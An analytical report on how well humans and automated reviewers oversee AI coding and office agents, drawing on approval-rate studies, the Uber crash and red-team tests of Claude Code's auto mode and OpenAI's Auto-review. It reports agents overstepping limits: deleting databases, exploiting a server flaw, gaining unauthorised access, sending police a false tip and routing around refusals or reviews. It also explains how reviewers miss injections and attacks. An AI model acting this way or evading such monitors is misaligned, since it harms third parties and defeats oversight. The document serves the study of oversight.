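The testers would have added very little as a second check. If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the reviewer, they would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% with the reviewer alone. Testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the ones it missed were probably harder for people to catch too. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

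People also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. An accountant who had to approve all 500 of the invoice agent's actions would reach the 50th prompt a tenth of the way through the task.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test, and it used the result to justify changing that product's default. The company gives no examples of the dangerous commands and doesn't report how many different ones it used. If there were only ten, the reviewer might have scored 89% instead of 100% mostly because it kept missing one of them. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer blocked in this study, so we can't tell how much of the reviewer's score came from blocking too much. A reviewer that blocked everything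 would have scored 100%.

The testers had no stake in the code, and someone who approves a destructive command in a test environment may assume that nothing there is worth protecting. Their experience is also unclear, since the article calls them "professional testers" while the caption of its chart, which Willison quotes, calls them "paid developers". But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Having a stake also does not guarantee safety, since Grigorev let an agent run "terraform destroy" on his own infrastructure.

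With 1,053 testers, chance alone would move the catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. But each tester saw just one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the average whether a few careful people would catch nearly all such commands or everyone would catch about one in seven. In the first case, a company could solve the problem by choosing its approvers well.

The fall from 17% to 5% may have several causes, including approval fatigue. The testers may have learned that the prompts were harmless and started to demand more evidence before objecting, as people do when they search for rare targets. Some may have been in a hurry to finish. People who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in that group. If there were 100, the true rate could plausibly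 be from 2% to 11%, which is still below 17%. The decline is probably real, but giving approvers more breaks might not help, because fatigue may not be the main cause.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions, where users had something to lose. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, rating how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

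Developers working on their own systems would probably catch more than 13.6%, but it's hard to tell from this study how much more. Anthropic conceded in its March 2026 account of auto mode that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The August result doesn't contradict this, because it measures how carefully people checked rather than how well they could have checked.

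### Where people did better

People with no background in software did much better in an independent experiment (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

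The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. One of the seven excessive actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would consider dangerous and 30 of the 34 approved. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the excessive actions. Still, 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

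Several differences could explain why this catch rate was over four times Anthropic's. Participants answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the requests were excessive, so they had reason to stay alert. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved, while coding agents often show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

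Fewer prompts did not obviously help. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participants. They blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than people who saw all 18 actions. But the whole session took about 11 minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well people review actions for hours at a time.

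Programmers who check an agent's finished work miss many problems too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers short tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants found and fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 cases (39%), even though the instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions. Developers often trust passed tests, and Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found them treating test results as a guarantee that code was correct.

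Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied a lot in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

People sometimes check an agent's account of an action instead of its result. In the first user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a restaurant order. The participant believed it, but only two were in the basket.

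### How people use prompts at work

In ordinary use, people approve almost every request. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 account, and 97% according to its August announcement. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

Some of these rules are so broad that they remove most of the protection. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission prompts switched off. A company may therefore have a human-in-the-loop policy while its developers' settings let agents act without approval.

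Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This was least common for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and most common for using the internet or outside services (36%).

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were not much more careful about approving actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the gap could be due to chance. This matters because an action can do harm without leaving a trace in the code. For example, an agent could send a password to an outside website while writing a bug fix that looks perfect in review.

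Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues found that this difference largely remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve carelessly may run into more incidents, so the difference doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

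*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 107 software practitioners surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that using an agent "defeats the point of being faster" if it needs a click every ten seconds.

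These are people's own descriptions of their habits, and they may well be flattering.

### What an approval rate can't show

Many users may click through prompts by reflex, as Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate, but that rate is poor evidence for it. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject those 10 and approve the rest, for an approval rate of 99.9%, only 0.1 percentage points lower than that of someone who approves everything.

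Real users reject 3% of prompts, or 300 of the 10,000, so at least 290 of those rejections have nothing to do with danger. The agent may have picked the wrong file, for example, or the user may have changed their mind. The table shows three imaginary reviewers who each approve 97% of the prompts.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions blocked, of 10 | Harmless actions rejected | Dangerous actions that get through |
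|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 3% at random | 0.3 | 299.7 | 9.7 |
| Catches 13.6% of dangers, like the testers | 1.4 | 298.6 | 8.6 |
| Catches 90% of dangers | 9 | 291 | 1 |

Nobody could tell these reviewers apart by their approval rates. An override rate has the same weakness, because it is 100% minus the approval rate. IMDA's advice to track it is reasonable if a low figure only prompts the company to investigate. But if the company set the accountant a target for overrides, the accountant could meet it by rejecting harmless emails.

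The rise from 93% to 97% between March and August is equally hard to interpret. Users may have grown more tired of prompts, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or users who often objected may have switched to another mode.

Anthropic also contrasts single actions with plans. Users reject 39% of plans, and Anthropic suggests that people may scrutinise plans more. The difference could also arise because a plan contains more to object to. If a plan has 16 steps and users object to each one independently 3% of the time, they will object to something in 1 − 0.97^16 = 39% of plans without any extra scrutiny.

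*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that users of coding agents pushed back in 45.7% of turns across almost 18,000 real sessions, for instance by correcting the agent or reporting that something didn't work. Users may find it easier to judge a result than a command that hasn't run yet.

Approval rates are ambiguous even when researchers follow the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The 400 reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their first tenth of reviews to their last. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

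Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this, because reviewers who were only learning to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. That conclusion seems premature, because the number of comments depends on the faults in the code as well as the reviewers' effort. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved.

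An approval also isn't good evidence of what the user wants. Some of Yan's participants set general rules for the assistant before the day began and mostly told it to ask them each time. They then approved 24 of 56 requests to do things they had said it should never do. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so software shouldn't treat it as permission to stop asking.

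### How to measure rubber-stamping

Planting test actions, like the fake threats in airport X-rays, is the most direct way to find out whether approvers are rubber-stamping. Anthropic's study had only one per person. Planting several at random points in each approver's normal work would also show how approvers differ and whether they get worse during the day. Ten per approver would be enough for a rough check. Someone who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions would have only a 4% chance of blocking four or more of the ten, while someone who catches 60% would have only a 5% chance of blocking three or fewer.

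The company should also measure the false alarm rate, since an accountant who rejects half of all emails without reading them will catch about half of the planted ones. And it should check that a rejection stops the action. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex was still complying with the refusals.

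A second person, without knowing the accountant's decisions, could also re-examine actions that the accountant approved. This would find dangers that nobody thought to plant, but a random sample would contain few of them. In the example with 10,000 prompts, an accountant with the testers' catch rate would let through about 9 dangerous actions among 9,700 approvals, so a random sample of 1,000 approvals would contain roughly one. The company would do better to re-examine every large payment and every email to a new recipient.

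Approvers' own assessments of how well they are doing are nearly useless. When Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Yan's participants felt similarly in control under all three permission designs, although one design blocked far fewer excessive actions.

Review time is more informative, but mainly when it is short. An accountant who approves a two-page email in one second hasn't read it, but one who takes an hour may have spent most of it on something else. In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as comments fell, probably because submissions were waiting in a queue. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but some of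 the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

The software can also record whether the approver opened the evidence. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the changes to their code were less likely to approve several risky types of action, including destructive commands. If the accountant approves all 20 of the invoice agent's emails without opening any attachments, the company knows that nobody has checked them for a supplier's confidential prices.

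## Is watching a running agent better than approving each step?

If people approve most of an agent's requests without reading them, a company might make better use of their attention by letting the agent run while someone watches. An accountant, for example, would no longer click through 500 prompts and would step in only when something looked wrong. But this human-on-the-loop oversight prevents harm only if the watcher notices the problem, understands it and stops the agent in time.

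A watcher has to complete those three steps between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm, and how long that gives them depends on the agent's pace. An approver has no such deadline because the agent waits for an answer.

### Keeping up with the agent

Suppose the invoice agent takes an action every three seconds and the accountant needs ten seconds to check one. After 25 minutes, the agent has finished its 500 actions, but the accountant has checked only 150. The accountant finishes checking the hundredth action almost 12 minutes after the agent took it.

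An accountant watching an agent work would sensibly skip the harmless reads and sums. Watching can work well for harm that builds up slowly. If the agent starts to pay fifty duplicate invoices of $300 each, an accountant who stops it after the fifth saves the company $13,500. Watching works badly for an email that leaks a supplier's prices, because the first visible sign of the leak may be the sent email. The company would do better to require approval for such emails, even though approvers miss a lot.

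The advantage of watching over reading isolated prompts is that the watcher sees the order of events. In Hossain and colleagues' example, someone following the log could see the agent copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv before it tried to send that file to the auditor.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) doubted that people could do this kind of monitoring. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft, where engineers install a computer because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the computer decides faster and takes more factors into account, the operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

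Drawing on earlier vigilance experiments, Bainbridge also argued that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An agent's log is busier, but the dangerous entries are just as rare. Bainbridge's solution was an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

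### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with about ten sessions behind them interrupted 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

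Anthropic thinks users are shifting from approving every action to stepping in when it matters. This is plausible, partly because the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, well past Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention.

The figures also fit a less flattering explanation, in which users supervise less and interruptions partly replace rejections. A user who gets a prompt for every action can simply say no, while a user who has turned prompts off has to interrupt. As a rough check, this switch could explain the whole rise if users interrupted 1% of turns with prompts on and 21% with prompts off:

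- New users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%
- Experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A gap that large seems unlikely, so something else probably changed too. Experienced users may watch more skilfully, or, as Anthropic acknowledges, they may take on harder tasks that need more of their input.

Most interruptions seem to have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five common reasons that Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

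Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also counts this as progress. Interventions can rise because supervision improves or fall because the agent does, so a company can't judge its oversight by counting them. Like an approval rate, the count doesn't show how many dangerous actions got through.

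Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give the agent more freedom. The true figures are probably lower, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

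Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That rate is reassuring for a typical action but less so for a long task, because a chain of 500 actions would contain four irreversible ones on average, and the watcher would have to spot them among the other 496.

Anthropic also couldn't link the classified actions into complete chains, although the model had each action's context, including the conversation up to that point. The change of state file that led to Grigorev's accident would probably have looked reversible on its own. Some of the actions may also have been simulations, so the 0.8% doesn't measure real damage.

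Anthropic concluded that rules requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and would gain from lighter rules, but the low catch rate in its later test of approvals supports its conclusion. The usage data don't show that watching is safer, because they don't measure how much harm either method prevented.

### Taking over from a machine

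People who have only been monitoring an automated system often struggle to take over when it fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, which Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied in a 1995 paper. One cause is that people lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening around them and what it means. Another is that their skills fade without practice.

Bainbridge observed that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

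Taking over from an agent is easier in one respect than taking over an aircraft in flight, because a person can usually stop the agent and then spend an hour reading its log. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and stopping an agent often is. But stopping halfway can leave unfinished work that needs cleaning up, and Grigorev's agent deleted his database while cleaning up after a process that he had stopped.

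The watcher's attention matters far more when there is no time to pause and think. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

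| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could see her |
| About 2 | Full braking would still stop the car in time, but not after this |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back its response for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
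| 0.2 | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The alarm sounded almost two seconds after the last chance to stop. Uber had programmed the delay to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to take control. It had also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

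The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. On the night of the crash, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone streamed a video throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's failure to deal with automation complacency as a contributing factor.

Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to blaming the operator first, arguing that so many routine trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable. "Inevitable" seems too strong for someone who chose to stream a video, but Green is right that blaming the operator doesn't make the design safer. Uber relied mainly on one person's attention to prevent a fatal mistake, in a task that the NTSB itself says humans are "very poor" at.

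Uber could have discovered the problem earlier. It had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one. When it resumed testing, it put the second operator back, kept Volvo's braking system on and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds.

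The invoice company could similarly pause the agent when the accountant closes the log or stops responding. That would prevent the agent from running unwatched through lunch, but the company still wouldn't know whether the accountant understands what is on the screen.

The crash shows how little protection a watcher provides if the alarm comes too late and nobody checks that they are watching. One crash isn't enough to estimate how often watchers fail, since successful interventions rarely lead to an investigation.

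### Does oversight wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". An accountant who stops matching invoices by hand slowly loses the knowledge needed to recognise a bad match. The accountant then relies more on the agent and gets even less practice.

They also describe a possible feedback loop in training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, a tired user who approves a confident, easily skimmed plan helps train the next agent to write more plans like it. That agent's mistakes are then even harder for later users to spot.

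The skill loss is plausible and agrees with Bainbridge, who thought the most reliable systems might need the most investment in training their operators. But some of the evidence is rather indirect. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is quite different from supervising an agent for months. They rightly present the training loop as a hypothesis.

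They propose six kinds of remedy. For the invoice company, these might include:

- having the accountant record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation
- grouping related actions so that the accountant can review them together
- checking for signs of fading attention, such as faster reviews with the same approval rate
- having the accountant reconcile some invoices without the agent
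- scheduling breaks and rotating the job among several people
- giving the job to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the agent's work

The last suggestion is good for a large company, but a developer working alone can't follow it because they are both the user and the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring attention is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without paying more attention.

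Perhaps the best objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Anthropic's usage data give this some support, since users supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

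Both sides may be right, but about different kinds of mistakes. Users will probably get better at catching common mistakes because they see them often enough to learn from them. Few users will ever see an agent delete a production database, so they may only learn to assume that it won't happen.

None of this makes watching clearly better than approving each step. In both cases the agent does the work, and the person gets out of practice.

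### Finding out months later

If nobody is watching, an agent's mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's models took actions they shouldn't have on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. For example, the models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.

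In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description.

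The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

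By luck, the tip went to spam and never reached an investigator, so it did little damage. If detectives had received it, they could have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist. Anthropic also couldn't correct its instructions until it learned of the problem, so any later run that used them had the same gap.

A person watching that run could have warned the police the same night, even if they were too slow to stop the submission. The model's other behaviour might have given a watcher more notice. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which the model can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A watcher should therefore look closely at what an agent does after it runs into a restriction.

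But nobody can watch every run at this scale, and searching the logs afterwards can miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. That incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August.

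It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. Reviewing those at ten seconds each would take one person almost 13 years of full-time work.

After finding the false tip and the other unintended actions, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It had already built something like the alarm that Bainbridge recommended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The person then has time to work out what happened because the agent has already stopped.

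That classifier looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It might well have missed the false tip, because Anthropic had deliberately given the model internet access and the model was filling in a public form.

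## Can an automated reviewer take the human's place?

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's test it blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. But it has to use a written record to infer what the user wanted, and most of the mistakes Anthropic examined came from reading the user's consent too broadly.

### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Reads and edits inside the project folder skip the reviewer. It mostly handles shell commands and contact with outside systems. For each of these, Claude Code sends the reviewer the user's messages and a list of what the agent has done. It leaves out all of the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, such as the contents of files and web pages.

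Anthropic withholds the explanations because the agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It withholds the results because they may contain planted instructions. If a supplier's note tells the invoice agent to post passwords to a website, the reviewer never reads the note, but it can still see that the user didn't ask for that. A separate check scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempted hijack.

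When Anthropic also showed the reviewer the agent's messages and the results, the reviewer was worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Showing it only the agent's actions produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The compromise is to show it the user's messages and the agent's actions. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", though, the reviewer has no way to check whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

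The review has two stages:

1. The model gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs at once.
2. If it flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

In both stages, the reviewer has instructions to judge what the action would really do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should judge the script. It compares the action with the block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement. Then it considers what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

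In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The automated reviewer caught the mismatch.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user normally takes over the decisions, but Claude Code ends the run if the agent is running unattended. Claude Code also denies an action if the reviewer returns no verdict, according to Anthropic's documentation.

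Agents that delegate work need an extra check. A helper agent gets its instructions from the first agent, so everything it does looks as if a user requested it. The reviewer therefore checks the instructions before the helper receives them, and checks the helper's actions when it reports back.

### How often it gets the answer wrong

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026. The harmless actions came from its own employees' use of Claude Code.

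| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system usable by releasing most of the harmless actions that the first stage blocks. If all 500 of the invoice agent's actions went to the reviewer, the first stage alone would block about 42 harmless ones, enough to reach the 20-block limit halfway through the task. With both stages, the reviewer would block two harmless actions. But the second stage also releases about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught.

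The 17% miss rate rests on about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. This matters to the invoice company, whose agent has a 39% chance of doing harm over a 500-action task. A reviewer that missed 17% of harmful actions would cut that chance to 8%, just below the company's threshold of 10%. But given the uncertainty in the miss rate, the chance of harm with the reviewer could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%, so the company can't be sure the reviewer would bring it below the threshold.

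The 52 actions are also a selected group. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed aren't in the sample, and the reviewer may find those harder to catch too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected that the agent was about to do something dangerous, such as deleting something or overwriting a project's shared history, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't authorised the agent to overwrite history. Approving one action doesn't authorise a similar one later, either. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

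Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using 128 requests they wrote with a clear purpose but with the target, scope or risk left open. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed. It never examines edits inside the project folder, and when these are included, 81.0% of the unauthorised actions went through.

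Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since their test in April. But the gap suggests that a company's miss rate will depend heavily on how clearly its staff write instructions. For example, "Sort out the duplicate payments" could mean listing them or asking the bank to reverse them.

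The unexamined edits are a separate problem. Agents in the test often lacked the usual command for a job and edited a file instead, which had the same effect without a review. If the invoice company kept its ledger as a file in the project folder, the agent could also rewrite the ledger without a review.

### Less harm in real sessions?

Anthropic's August comparison of flagged sessions from people's own work found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant 7 or more. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

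Even apart from users' choice of mode, the flagging could create a gap where none exists. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 24 of which do serious harm, and the safety systems flag all the harmful ones. If they flag 1,000 auto mode sessions in total but only 381 manual ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 2.4% and 6.3%, although the two modes are equally dangerous. This could happen if, for example, the systems tend to flag sessions in which the reviewer blocked something. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it compared or what share of each mode its systems flagged.

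The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Auto mode lets agents work for longer, so each session may contain more actions that could go wrong.

Grading by a model adds another difficulty, because the grader had to judge how explicitly the user had asked for each action, which is what the reviewer most often gets wrong. A grader that was equally lenient about what counts as consent would count some of the reviewer's misses as requested, making auto mode look safer than it is. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which used Claude models to grade reviews by other Claude models, warns that such graders can favour outputs like their own. Anthropic doesn't name its grading model or report how often people agreed with its grades.

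The comparison is consistent with the experiment on paid testers, so auto mode is probably safer than manual approval as most people practise it. The size of the difference is much less certain.

Anthropic's evidence from customers is weaker. At Gusto, one of the companies it describes, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the reviewer is useful, but false alarms alone could explain it. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. Even if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the reviewer would block about five harmless actions for every dangerous one it blocked.

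### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic also invited Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, to attack the reviewer. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and gave Anthropic a set of those that had succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

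Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic didn't just memorise the examples. The 7% is harder to interpret because it includes attacks Anthropic had seen, and Anthropic warns that the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms the collaboration but gives no miss rates. It lists questions that developers of such reviewers still have to settle, including what it means for a user to authorise an action during a task that runs for days.

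Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a second test, on prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the reviewer or other added safeguards, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The result is therefore mostly due to the models themselves, and the test shows little about how good the reviewer is.

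The same test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review cut successful attacks by roughly two-thirds. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published these figures, and the test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. A perfect score on 72 scenarios is evidently a poor predictor of how an automated reviewer will handle a new one.

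### OpenAI's Auto-review

Auto-review answers Codex's requests for approval to act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the refused actions and asked the user about the other three, so a person would have answered three requests instead of 720.

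OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice from Anthropic about what to show its reviewer, Auto-review. According to OpenAI, Auto-review receives the agent's visible messages and the relevant results but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can occasionally inspect files. In Hossain and colleagues' example, it could open report.csv and find the raw invoice rows that the user wanted to withhold from the auditor, but it might also read the planted instructions that caused the problem.

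Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that aimed to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The latter rate fell to 90.2% when they included attacks that deleted or tampered with data, although they thought many of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block.

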